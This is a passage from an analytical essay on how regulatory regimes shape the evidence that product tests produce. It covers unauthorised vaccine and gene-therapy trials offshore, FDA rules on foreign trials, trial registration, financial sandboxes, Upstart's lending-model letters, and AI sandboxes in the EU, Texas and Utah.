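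That result excludes the other three participants. The company told Bloom that it removed them after two shots. But one man told KFF Health News that he stayed away after a single dose because Halford dismissed his tiredness and ringing ears as a cold. A woman from Colorado had numbness and a 30-day outbreak after her second shot, and Halford removed her when she came back for the third. Halford had promised to follow everyone's reactions for a year, but he stopped sending questionnaires to two people who said they had been dropped.

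Without a control group, nobody can tell whether the vaccine caused these symptoms. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, yet it stopped tracking some of the people who reported harm. Even if none of the 17 others had suffered a serious side effect, the true risk could have been as high as 16%, by the same calculation used for Zipline's flights.

A journal rejected Halford's paper in December 2016. One reviewer called it "partly a vision, partly science, and partly wishful thinking" and found that the data demonstrated neither safety nor efficacy. Halford died in June 2017. That autumn, Rational Vaccines (2017) said that he had died before he could make the revisions needed for publication. The company promised to publish the results. Five years after his death, Illinois Times found that neither those results nor a 2021 follow-up study had been published. According to Fernández, the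 follow-up study found "no side effects". At the time, three people whom Halford had injected, two of them on St Kitts, were suing the company over lasting symptoms.

### What the investigations found

St Kitts was not a lenient venue on paper, since it had an ethics committee for medical research. Its former chief medical officer said that around the same time he had shut down another unauthorised site, which was testing a stem-cell product. The government said nobody had approached its health ministry or medical board about the vaccine, according to KFF Health News' *St. Kitts Launches Probe Of Herpes Vaccine Tests On U.S. Patients*. Fernández said Halford had told him otherwise. The government opened an investigation but has apparently never published findings.

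The FDA has no jurisdiction over a foreign trial whose organisers do not seek its approval, but it does have jurisdiction over unapproved injections in the United States. Reporters discovered that Halford had given those too. He injected patients in Illinois hotel rooms in 2013 and gave at least one St Kitts participant booster shots in Springfield, where he worked. A federal official later said he had injected at least 15 people besides himself between 2011 and 2014. The stricter US rules did not stop him because he hid the injections.

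The university first denied responsibility for the St Kitts trial. According to KFF Health News' *University Was Tipped Off To Possible Unauthorized Trials Of Herpes Vaccine*, it then told federal agencies in an October 2017 memo that Halford had committed "serious noncompliance", but kept this from the public until the memo was released under a records request. In April 2018, KFF Health News' *FDA Launches Criminal Investigation Into Unauthorized Herpes Vaccine Research* reported the FDA's investigation. Illinois Times reports that no charges resulted, and that the federal office for research protections told the university in September 2022 that it would impose no sanctions. The university had paused its own misconduct inquiry on the FDA's orders, and the FDA had not let it resume.

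So the participants never got an official account of what Halford had injected or where he had made it. The company still uses the trial to promote its vaccine. In February 2026 the Herpes Viruses Association, a British patient charity, attended a webinar with Fernández and two doctors. The three were offering the vaccine at a clinic in Honduras for $9,000 and in Munich for €12,000. The charity's *Update on RVx* says it was told that outbreaks in the 17 St Kitts patients had fallen from more than 24 a year to one or two, and that every patient had shown some improvement.

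A fall from 24 outbreaks to two is a 12-fold reduction, compared with the 3.2-fold reduction in symptomatic days announced in 2016. Outbreaks and symptomatic days are different measures, and patients may have improved further over time, but there are no published data to check this against. Richard Mancuso, an enthusiastic St Kitts participant, told Illinois Times that he still had three or four outbreaks a year.

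In its press release *Three-phase treatment offers patients with HSV infections an alternative to perpetual antiviral* (2026), the Honduran clinic, GARM Clinic, claims 50 to 90% fewer outbreaks, based on 13 years of use in hundreds of patients. The release does not name the product or cite a study. If the product is the same vaccine, that use began in 2013, when Halford was injecting people in hotel rooms.

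### Gene therapy in Próspera

The clinic is in Próspera, a special economic zone on the island of Roatán. Halford avoided the rules on St Kitts, whereas Próspera advertises that its rules are light. According to *The Island Where People Go to Cheat Death* in The New Republic, Próspera's website claimed that companies could reach the market there 10 to 100 times faster than in the United States.

Minicircle, a Texas company, ran a trial in Próspera, Honduras, of a gene therapy that makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. The registry entry, as copied by Syfrah (2024), lists 43 participants, all of whom received the treatment. They could report side effects through an online form, and the trial followed them for three months. It ended on 31 August 2023. Ten days later, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson had his first dose of the therapy, which cost $25,000.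 Fortune (2023) reported that he declared himself "a genetically enhanced human".

Minicircle has since released a preprint, which no journal has reviewed. According to *Bryan Johnson’s Gene Therapy in Honduras*, by Gene Food, a company that sells nutrition reports, follistatin levels roughly doubled, while body fat and one estimate of biological age, based on chemical marks on DNA, fell. The registry entry lists two such estimates. The trial had no control group, so a change of diet could explain the lost fat. Gene Food also objects that the preprint gives no evidence on the safety of Minicircle's own method of delivering the gene, and that an unspecified review board at the clinic giving the injections had approved the trial.

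Minicircle divides a newer trial, which combines follistatin with klotho, a protein linked to ageing, between two countries. According to the CenterWatch entry *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy*, participants receive the injections outside FDA jurisdiction, while the American site only takes blood samples and runs tests such as cognitive assessments. The measurements could be as good as those in any American trial, but the FDA does not review the injections beforehand. Flook (2026), in *Unregulated gene therapy for longevity to launch*, reports that the company has a waiting list for klotho therapy in Honduras, the Bahamas or Panama, before any rigorous trial.

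Another company, Unlimited Bio, put a gene therapy on sale in Próspera within six months of incorporating there. Russia had approved the therapy in 2011 for poor circulation in the legs. The company now wants to test it in combination with follistatin in healthy people over 45. In December 2025 its chief executive, Ivan Morgunov, told Pharmaceutical Technology that the trial would start in January and produce data by April. Clinical Trials Finder's *CALM-AF-AI* gives a start date of 31 March 2026 and a target of 12 participants.

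Morgunov also said that he did not believe the FDA or its European counterpart would approve such therapies on human data from Próspera. His plan depends little on their approval, because he intends to sell the treatment in Próspera after early trials, mostly to foreigners. A company that never intends to seek approval elsewhere has less reason to collect evidence that would satisfy a regulator there. However, Unlimited Bio is also competing for a longevity prize whose organisers specify measures such as walking distance and leg strength, so it may collect better evidence than the zone's rules require.

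### Australia's notification scheme

In 2017, Fernández named Mexico and Australia as the next places to test if the FDA rejected the St Kitts data. Australia is popular for first trials in humans because the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), does not review most of them in advance. Under its Clinical Trial Notification scheme, a sponsor obtains approval from a human research ethics committee and from the institution hosting the trial, then notifies the TGA online and pays a fee. The trial can often start within a couple of months.

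The Australian scheme is more lenient than the system in the United States, where the FDA first examines the laboratory and animal data and can block the trial. But it drops only the advance review by the regulator, the TGA. The ethics committee must be registered with the country's medical research council, so a sponsor cannot simply create its own, and it must assess the science as well as the consent forms. The trial must follow good clinical practice, the international standard for running trials and recording their data. National guidelines call for the trial to be publicly registered before the first participant joins. Sponsors must report serious unexpected reactions, and the TGA can inspect a site or stop a trial.

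An Australian committee would have asked Halford where he made his vaccine and who would look after people who fell ill. He would probably also have needed a licence for a genetically modified virus. The trial might never have happened, or might have happened a few months later with records that others could use.

The scheme's weakness is its heavy reliance on the committees. A regulator sees confidential data on many similar drugs and may recognise a danger that a hospital committee has never seen. For some of the riskiest cell and tissue products, Australia therefore requires the TGA's approval in advance. Companies also go there for reasons besides speed, including tax refunds of up to 43.5% of a small company's eligible research spending. But they regularly use Australian results to support applications in America and Europe, so trials that start quickly can still produce useful evidence.

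### What the FDA requires of a foreign trial

An American regulation, 21 CFR 312.120, sets out when the FDA will accept a foreign trial that began without its permission. Older versions relied on the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of ethical principles for doctors. Since 2008 the test has been good clinical practice, and it works as follows:

1. The trial must be well designed and well conducted, with monitoring and records that make the results credible.
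2. An independent ethics committee must approve it before it starts and keep reviewing it while it runs. Participants must give informed consent, normally before they join.
3. The FDA must be able to check the data by inspecting the site, if it considers that necessary.
4. The sponsor must submit a file on how it ran the trial. This covers the investigators' qualifications, the facilities, the protocol and results, the drug's composition, the committee's decision, any payments to participants, and how the sponsor monitored the work. The FDA can ask for individual patients' records too.

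If a trial does not meet the conditions on conduct or inspection, the FDA will not accept it as support for an application but will still examine the data. This is sensible because a badly run trial can reveal a danger even when it cannot prove a benefit.

The St Kitts trial fails at the second step, so Fernández's plan to submit its data had little chance. Minicircle's follistatin trial had a review board, but the board was at the clinic giving the injections, and the company would need to show that it was independent. An Australian trial should pass if the sponsor followed the local rules, and the regulation does not penalise a trial for starting quickly.

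The regulation also does not ensure that the patients resemble Americans. A separate rule, 21 CFR 314.106, covers applications based only on foreign data. It requires that the results apply to the American population and medical practice, that the investigators have recognised competence, and that the FDA be able to inspect if it sees a need.

### Trials from a single country

In 2022, the FDA applied these standards to sintilimab, a lung-cancer drug from Innovent and Eli Lilly. The main trial had 397 patients, all in China. It compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone, but by then American doctors were giving many such patients chemotherapy plus a similar immunotherapy. The trial was also designed to measure how long the cancer stayed under control rather than how long patients lived. The FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies needed to run further trials relevant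 to American patients, and the agency declined to approve the drug.

Two drugs from another Chinese developer, Hutchmed, show that a multinational trial can change the FDA's decision. In 2022 the agency turned down surufatinib, a drug for neuroendocrine tumours tested in two large trials in China and a small American study meant to link their results to US patients. In 2023 it approved fruquintinib, a bowel cancer drug tested in a Chinese trial and another with 691 patients in 14 countries.

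The FDA makes exceptions for foreign data when patients have few alternatives. In 2023, it approved toripalimab for nasopharyngeal cancer, which is rare in the United States but common in southern China. The evidence came entirely from Asia, mostly from China. Finding enough patients for an American trial would have taken years, so requiring one would have delayed a useful drug and added little certainty.

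Early trials in China raise a different problem, because companies mainly use them to decide which drugs to test in larger trials elsewhere. Chinese hospitals can run some first studies in humans with their own ethics approval and no trial permit from the national drug regulator. Since September 2025, the regulator has also offered a 30-working-day review for certain innovative drugs, half the usual limit. The Chinese government has tightened oversight of the hospital studies, with new rules for gene and cell therapies and similar techniques taking effect in May 2026.

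The United States is scrutinizing foreign trials more closely while also trying to compete for them. In June 2025 the FDA said it would stop new trials that sent Americans' cells for genetic engineering to China and other countries it considers hostile. It has also promised more foreign inspections, while the health department and Congress are trying to make early trials quicker to start at home.

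### Registration and hidden results

Inspectors can't check a trial they don't know about, and readers need to see a drug's failed trials to judge it. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with the medical journals. The FDA considered 38 trials positive, and the journals published all but one of these. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a way that made the result look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials seemed to have succeeded, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

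Trial registration is meant to prevent this selective disclosure. Before the first participant joins, the researchers enter the trial in a public database, with its planned size and the main outcome they will measure. Outsiders can then notice if the results are never published or if the published paper presents a different main outcome. The American database, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and leading journals began to require registration in 2005.

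Minicircle registered its follistatin trial in May 2024, eight months after the trial ended, when the company could already have known which measurements looked good. The public can still learn from the entry that the trial took place, but an entry made that late cannot show that the company chose its outcome measures in advance.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked for the effect of registration in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). They collected 55 large trials on preventing or treating heart disease, all funded by the institute that later paid for TOPCAT. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. At the earlier rate, about 14 of those 25 would have been positive, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

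Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers had previously been free to choose which outcome to emphasise after seeing the data. The later trials support this, since 12 of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If those trials had not registered a main outcome, researchers could have presented about half of them as successes, which is close to the earlier rate.

But all the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones had been registered in advance, so the study cannot separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, with statins and better blood-pressure treatment, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The easiest discoveries may also have come first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations: the share of trials using a placebo had not changed, and industry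 co-funding made no difference to the results. Registration probably explains some of the fall.

A register also needs results, but many sponsors post them late or not at all. A 2007 American law requires sponsors of most later-stage trials to report within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all by September 2019.

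An American trial of follistatin gene therapy in boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy was among those that reported results late. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT02354781* records that the results appeared in January 2020, 420 days after the deadline. The public could still see the results and exactly how late they were.

The law exempts phase 1 trials, the first small tests of safety, and both Halford and Minicircle classed their trials as phase 1. If they had run the same trials in the United States with the FDA's permission, the agency would have received reports of serious side effects, but Halford and Minicircle would not have had to post results publicly.

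## Financial sandboxes and the evidence they published

Financial sandboxes let firms try out products, such as savings apps and automated financial advice, on a limited number of real customers. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), began taking applications for its sandbox in June 2016, and more than 50 countries have since set up their own. The FCA relaxes some rules but helps to design each test, whereas Australia lets most early drug trials start without a review by its drug regulator.

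### From application to final report

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes the sandbox's first year. Firms applied to join one of two six-month test periods each year. An applicant had to show that it was doing or supporting financial business in the UK, that its product was genuinely new and could benefit consumers, that it needed the sandbox, and that it was ready to start.

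Each accepted firm got a case officer, who helped it plan the test. Most start-ups also got a restricted authorisation, which let them do regulated business only up to the volumes in their test plans. The FCA could also waive rules, give guidance on how they applied, or promise not to take enforcement action. Every firm needed a plan for ending the test with as little harm to customers as possible. Before leaving, it had to give the FCA a final report on the outcomes.

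The FCA received 146 applications for the first two rounds and accepted 50. By October 2017, 41 of those firms had run or were running a test. The other nine could not go ahead, some because they failed to secure a partner.

The sandbox was stricter than ordinary rules in some respects. One firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend them 95% of its value interest-free. The FCA made it hold more capital than the regulations required so that it could fund those loans. Many firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing.

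In one test of automated financial advice, a human adviser checked each recommendation and could correct it before the customer received it. Those corrections would be excellent safety data, like the simulated collisions in Waymo's 2020 paper, but the FCA did not publish how many there were.

### What the FCA published

The FCA's 2017 report draws on the firms' final reports, but it describes the tests without naming the firms and gives few numbers. For example, customers testing one savings product saved at a significantly higher rate than a comparison group, but the FCA does not say how large the groups or the difference were. Another firm sent pounds to South Africa through a digital currency, and every transfer took less than an hour, but the report does not say how many transfers the firm made.

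Most of the FCA's measures of success were commercial. Of the firms in the first round, 75% completed their tests. About 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment. On consumer protection, the FCA reported that every test had followed its standard safeguards. It did not publish the number of complaints, refunds, customers who lost money or customers overall. Firms had to report to the FCA regularly during their tests, so it may well have had some of these figures.

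### Investment after joining the sandbox

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, examined whether joining the sandbox helped firms raise money. Promising firms might attract investors anyway, so the researchers compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that would join later. Their main sample has 56 firms from the first five rounds, with data for each quarter from 2014 to mid-2019. Leaving out some control variables, their model is:

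log(1 + money raised) = β × (1 after joining, 0 before) + a constant for each firm + a constant for each quarter

The firm constants account for lasting differences between firms, and the quarter constants account for good and bad times for fundraising, so β estimates the effect of joining. The estimate was about 15% more capital, or $700,000 for an average deal. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about 50% over the average of 6.1%.

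The 15% estimate is less precise than it looks. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added 1 to every amount before taking logs. With so many zeros, the estimate depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars, thousands or millions. However, two methods designed for data with many zeros gave a similar increase, so the sandbox probably helped firms raise money.

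Firms may also have joined just as they were about to raise money anyway, which is harder to rule out. Some may have delayed fundraising until the FCA accepted them. The researchers found no sign of an upward trend before firms joined, and got almost the same result when they compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never joined. Rejected applicants, especially those that only just missed out, would have made a better comparison because they had also wanted to join, but the FCA publishes only the names of the firms it accepts.

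The extra money began to arrive in the first quarter after firms joined the sandbox, while the six-month tests were still running. So at least some investors were responding to the FCA's decision to admit a firm, not to the firm's test results. Cornelli and colleagues suggest that FCA supervision reassured investors, and they found larger effects for young firms and foreign investors, cases in which investors usually know less about the firm. They also acknowledge that investors may have treated admission as a stamp of approval.

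About 75% of sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60% of similar firms outside. But neither investment nor survival shows that customers were safe, since a lender can please investors for years by overcharging borrowers. Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to measure effects on consumers. The legal scholar Hilary Allen reviewed the evidence in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), a decade after the FCA launched the idea. She concludes that sandboxes seem to benefit participating firms, but that the evidence does not show whether their innovations benefit anyone else.

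### How Upstart tested its lending model

The American company Upstart published more numbers, under a different kind of arrangement. Its partner banks use its machine-learning model to decide whether people qualify for loans and what interest rate they should pay. The model uses education and employment as well as credit history. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex or age. A lender can break that law unintentionally by using a model that disadvantages one group when a fairer model would serve the business just as well. Upstart was unsure how the law applied to a model with hundreds of variables.

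In September 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave Upstart its first no-action letter, a statement that a regulator does not intend to enforce certain rules against a company. The letter (CFPB, 2017) covered the main law against discrimination in lending. In return, Upstart had to test its model and report the results to the agency under a confidential compliance plan.

The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter* reported some of those results in August 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates that were 16% lower. The CFPB had not repeated the analysis, and it published only highlights that Upstart had agreed to share.

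Upstart built the traditional model itself rather than using a real bank's. In its application for a second letter, Upstart (2020) explains that it based such models on its own approximation of the credit-score variables in simple lending rules, plus details such as income, debt and recent credit inquiries. A real bank might have had a better model, so the comparison may have overstated the advantage of Upstart's.

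The comparison also covered only people who applied through Upstart, which set out to serve borrowers with short credit histories. Traditional scores work less well for these borrowers, so the improvement might be smaller among a bank's usual customers. This resembles site selection bias, except that the applicants are unrepresentative instead of the sites.

The 16% is also a relative figure. In its application, Upstart puts the difference in 2018 at 3.57 percentage points, which is still a useful saving for borrowers and implies average rates of roughly 22% under the traditional model and 19% under Upstart's.

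Approving more people for loans helps them only if they can repay. Upstart reported that recent defaults had been at or below its predictions. It also estimated that borrowers' credit scores rose by almost 15 points on average after 36 monthly payments. But that estimate leaves out borrowers who defaulted, the people an extra loan was most likely to hurt. The St Kitts vaccine results had a similar flaw.

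### Was the model fair?

According to the CFPB's update, approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every race, ethnicity and sex group that Upstart tested. Approvals can rise in every group while the gap between groups widens. Suppose a traditional model approves 40 of every 100 white applicants and 20 of every 100 Black applicants. If a new model approves 27% more of each, the numbers become 50.8 and 25.4, and the gap grows from 20 to 25.4.

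Upstart had tested for discrimination before it got the first letter, but gave the results to the CFPB confidentially and left them out of its public application, so outsiders had to run their own tests. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges* compared loan quotes for imaginary borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would pay $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a graduate of New York University.

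Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) sets out Upstart's reply. The centre, an advocacy group, had requested 26 quotes over two and a half months. Upstart said that changes during that time to its model and to the credit report behind the quotes accounted for about half of the price differences. It also said that the Howard graduate's rate was better than the rates in about half of the 26 quotes. The centre disputed the effect of the credit report and said its findings were consistent, although it had published only three of the quotes. Even on Upstart's account, the Howard graduate would have paid roughly $1,750 more for reasons unrelated to those changes.

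Until 2020, Upstart grouped colleges mainly by their students' average entrance-test scores, which put more than 95% of historically Black colleges in the bottom half. It then switched to grouping them by graduates' average income, with an adjustment that put colleges dominated by one minority group on an equal footing with the rest, on average. In December 2020 it also agreed with its critics to let the law firm Relman Colfax test the model independently.

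Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) reports no sign that individual variables were standing in for race or sex, and the differences in interest rates were too small to meet the firm's threshold for concern. But Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a meaningfully lower rate. Relman Colfax cautions that such gaps are common in credit models and do not prove a violation.

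The CFPB's 2019 update had mentioned no disparities that required further analysis under the compliance plan. Both findings could be correct, because Upstart had compared its model with the hypothetical traditional one, while Relman Colfax compared approval rates between groups. Relman Colfax had argued in 2021 that traditional models should not be the benchmark for fairness, since they may be unfair themselves.

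The monitor and Upstart never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. Suppose the current model scores 80 for accuracy, give or take one point, and a fairer model scores 79.5. The monitor would accept the fairer model because 79.5 is within that margin of error. Upstart would test the half-point difference itself, and could reject the fairer model if the difference was statistically significant. It argued that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible. The monitor replied that lenders may rarely adopt fairer models if they must exactly match the accuracy of existing ones, but conceded that a court could side with Upstart.

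### Results that belonged to older versions

The monitor found an alternative model that would probably have narrowed the approval gap while staying within the margin of error. But Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor could no longer recommend that alternative. It instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions.

The 27% figure was also soon out of date. Upstart put the increase in approvals at 27% for 2018 and 44% for 2019, and its model went through nine major versions between 2014 and 2020. The change from 27% to 44% could reflect a better model, different applicants or a change in the traditional model. To separate these causes, Upstart would need to run the old and new versions on the same applicants against the same traditional model.

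A test result is evidence about the version the company tested. It may also be strong evidence about the next version if the change is small, but nobody can be sure how strong without repeating at least part of the test. Amazon had the same problem when it kept changing its drones, and software is much easier to change than a drone.

The CFPB could revoke its 2017 letter if Upstart altered an important feature of its product. The second letter, CFPB (2020), was meant to last three years and required Upstart to give notice before making significant changes. Upstart also had to test regularly for discrimination, look for fairer models and give the agency access to the code behind these checks.

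### Why Upstart gave up its letter

In April 2022, Upstart notified the CFPB that it planned to add a large number of variables to its model, and the agency asked for more time to review them. Upstart then asked to end its no-action letter early so it could make the changes promptly, and the CFPB terminated the letter in June. In 2021, Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans through its platform, worth $11.8 billion. The published letters set no cap on lending, whereas the British sandbox limits the volume of each start-up's test.

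Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) quotes the agency's concern that people might mistake the letter for a finding that Upstart's model was legal. The CFPB said it "has not performed the analysis necessary" to decide whether it was, although it had been receiving Upstart's reports for more than four years. Both of Upstart's no-action letters disclaimed any endorsement, but a company with special permission from a regulator can easily seem to have the regulator's approval.

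The letter was lenient about enforcement but required more testing and reporting than lenders normally have to do. When Upstart gave it up, the company lost its legal protection but could change the model without waiting for the CFPB. Without the letter, the CFPB would probably have had less information about the model, and the public might never have seen the 27% figure. The gaps in the public evidence came mainly from confidentiality and from the agency's decision not to check the results before publishing them, so they are hard to blame on leniency.

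Payactiv, which gives workers early access to their wages, left a separate CFPB sandbox in 2022 for a similar reason. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022), the agency had warned the company that it might lose its approval over public statements that wrongly suggested a CFPB endorsement. Payactiv then asked to leave, partly so it could change its product without review. Because these programmes are voluntary, a regulator can lose its special access to a company's evidence just when a big change makes new tests most useful.

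### Do countries compete for firms with sandboxes?

In *Sandbox Boundaries*, Allen predicts that competition for financial technology firms will push countries to relax their sandboxes further and discourage regulators from sharing what they learn. Allen's examples include the CFPB's programme and a sandbox in Arizona, the state that had welcomed Uber. The concern about sharing seems reasonable, since a regulator that has attracted a promising firm has little incentive to tell rival regulators about the firm's problems.

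Allen also accepts that weaker consumer protection may be justified if regulators learn enough from the tests to protect consumers better later. In *The Sandbox Paradox*, Knight and Mitchell list common features of sandboxes, including a requirement that firms give regulators information, limits on customer numbers and provisions for compensation. They are concerned that sandboxes may give the chosen firms an unfair advantage over competitors.

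The FCA learned about problems in its sandbox that it could hardly have discovered from application forms. Firms testing digital currencies faced unpredictable transfer times, price swings and a shortage of exchanges. Banks refused accounts to several sandbox firms, apparently without looking closely at each case. The FCA published these findings, so regulators in other countries could use them too.

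The evidence that firms move between countries to use a sandbox is weaker. The FCA received applications from firms in Canada, Singapore and the United States, but it does not report that any relocated, and they may just have wanted British customers. Cornelli and colleagues cite evidence that financial technology firms raise more money after a country opens a sandbox, but that money could easily go to firms already there.

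A financial firm also gains less from moving its tests than a carmaker or drug company does. Permission from the FCA lets it serve customers in Britain, not in Singapore, so it usually has to test where it wants to sell. Firms would have more reason to shop around if a test in one country helped them sell in others, as may happen with national AI sandboxes in the European Union.

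## Legal exemptions for testing AI products

The European Union's AI Act could give companies an incentive to shop around that financial sandboxes mostly don't offer. When a company finishes a test in a national AI sandbox, the supervising authority writes an exit report, which authorities and certifiers must take "positively into account" when they assess the product for the EU market. Texas and Utah have also created AI sandboxes, and a bill in the US Congress would add a federal one.

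### Dates and status at the end of 2026

The AI Act originally gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox. Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update* reports that a deal reached in May 2026 moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. According to Forkast, by June only nine of the 27 member states had fully named the authorities that would oversee the Act, so the original deadline was unrealistic.

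The amendments also delay the duties on high-risk systems, the Act's category for AI that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, apply from August 2028. Before those dates, a sandbox mostly protects companies from fines under rules that do not yet apply, so they have little reason to join one except for advice.

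Texas passed its sandbox law in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's technology department must set up the sandbox in consultation with a new AI council, but GovTech reported around August that appointments were still pending. Utah's programme dates from 2024 and has a live test with published results.

The federal proposal, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, is not law. As of May 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2750* showed no action on the bill after its referral to a Senate committee on 10 September 2025.

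### The terms compared

The Utah column describes its agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions, because Utah negotiates terms separately with each company.

| | EU sandbox (Article 57) | EU real-world test (Article 60) | Texas | Utah (Doctronic) | SANDBOX Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Companies a national authority selects | Makers of high-risk systems in Annex III | Companies the state approves | A company that signs an agreement with the AI office and the licensing agency | Companies that apply to the White House science office |
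| How long | Set in each test plan | 6 months, plus 6 more | 36 months, extendable | 12 months, plus up to 12 more | 2 years, renewable up to 10 |
| Rules lifted | Fines under the Act, if the company follows the plan in good faith | The need to finish pre-sale checks first | State licensing and other waived rules | Enforcement of certain licensing and telehealth rules | Federal rules named in the waiver |
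| What to measure | Set in the plan | Set in the plan | Performance, risk control, user feedback | Approvals, refusals, agreement with doctors | Applicants describe benefits, risks and safeguards |
| Reports to the authority | Results for the exit report | Final outcomes | Quarterly | Monthly, plus a final report | Harms within 72 hours |
| What the public sees | An annual report or abstract; exit reports only by agreement | The register entry, only if the company consents | State's annual report to legislators | The contract and report summaries | That the company is in the sandbox |
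| Disclosure of failures | Authority's annual report covers incidents | Serious incidents, to the authority | No separate duty listed | Complaints and known harms, to the state | Harms, to regulators |

In every column, companies report failures to an authority, and the public learns about them second-hand, if at all. Texas has the weakest arrangement. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* describes quarterly reports. Without a separate deadline for incidents, the state might hear about a serious failure three months late. Texas cannot waive its bans on certain uses of AI, such as systems intended to discriminate unlawfully.

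Article 58 generally makes entry to the EU sandboxes free for small companies. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data collected for other purposes if they are developing AI in the public interest, for example in health care. The authority must publish a short summary of most such projects, which must include the expected results but need not include the actual ones.

### What the EU exempts as research

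The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a product goes on sale or into use. A company can therefore test a hiring algorithm on last year's job applications without reporting the results to any authority under the Act. Data protection and other laws still apply. A separate exemption covers systems built and used solely for scientific research.

The exemption for pre-sale testing ends when the company tests its product in real-world conditions. If a company tests a hiring algorithm on real applicants, someone may miss out on a job because of an undetected fault, and the harm to that person is the same whether or not the company calls it a test. A broad exemption would also let companies use a product on the public indefinitely and call it research, much as Japan called its whaling research.

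Article 60 sets the conditions for real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox. The company must submit a plan to the national authority that polices products on the market. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company may go ahead, unless national law requires explicit approval. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test that meets these conditions does not count as putting the product on the market, so the company can run it before completing the checks required for sale.

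The company must register the test in an EU database, but only the authorities and the European Commission can see the entry unless the company agrees to publish it. The public may therefore be unable to check for missing results, which it can do with a clinical trial register.

### Testing outside the EU

A company can avoid Article 60 by testing elsewhere. The Act covers foreign companies if they sell their systems in the EU or if people there use the output, so a trial on job applicants in Texas would normally fall outside it. The Act doesn't prohibit the company from using the results to support a later launch in Europe, and for most Annex III uses, the company assesses its own compliance.

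The main limit is on what foreign test results can prove. The data used to train and test a high-risk system must reflect the place and setting where people will use it, as far as its purpose requires. For example, job applications from Texas would be poor evidence of how a hiring system treats applicants in France. This rule addresses site selection bias more directly than the FDA's general rule on foreign trials, which mainly concerns whether a trial was ethical and well run.

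However, the EU has weaker means of checking a foreign test. The company must keep test logs and signed reports in its technical file, and authorities can demand to see them. But the Act does not require approval of a foreign test by an independent ethics committee, or access to the test site as a condition for accepting the results. If a company ran three trials in Texas and left the two with bad results out of its file, a European authority would probably never find out.

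### How Utah's prescription pilot works

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew existing prescriptions by chatting with Doctronic's AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the price as $4 and the number of eligible medicines as about 190. The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out the process:

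1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, an electronic record of dispensed medicines.
3. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests.
4. It sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI, or passes the case to a doctor.

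The AI cannot prescribe a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

Utah agreed not to enforce its rules against practising without a licence, along with some telehealth rules. For example, the AI does not have to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctors are also protected from discipline for being named as the prescriber on AI renewals without dealing with the patient. Privacy law still applies, and patients can still sue.

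Human review decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, doctors check every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. According to Nonalgorithmic, the limits of 250 and 1,000 apply to each group of medicines, which would mean many more reviews.

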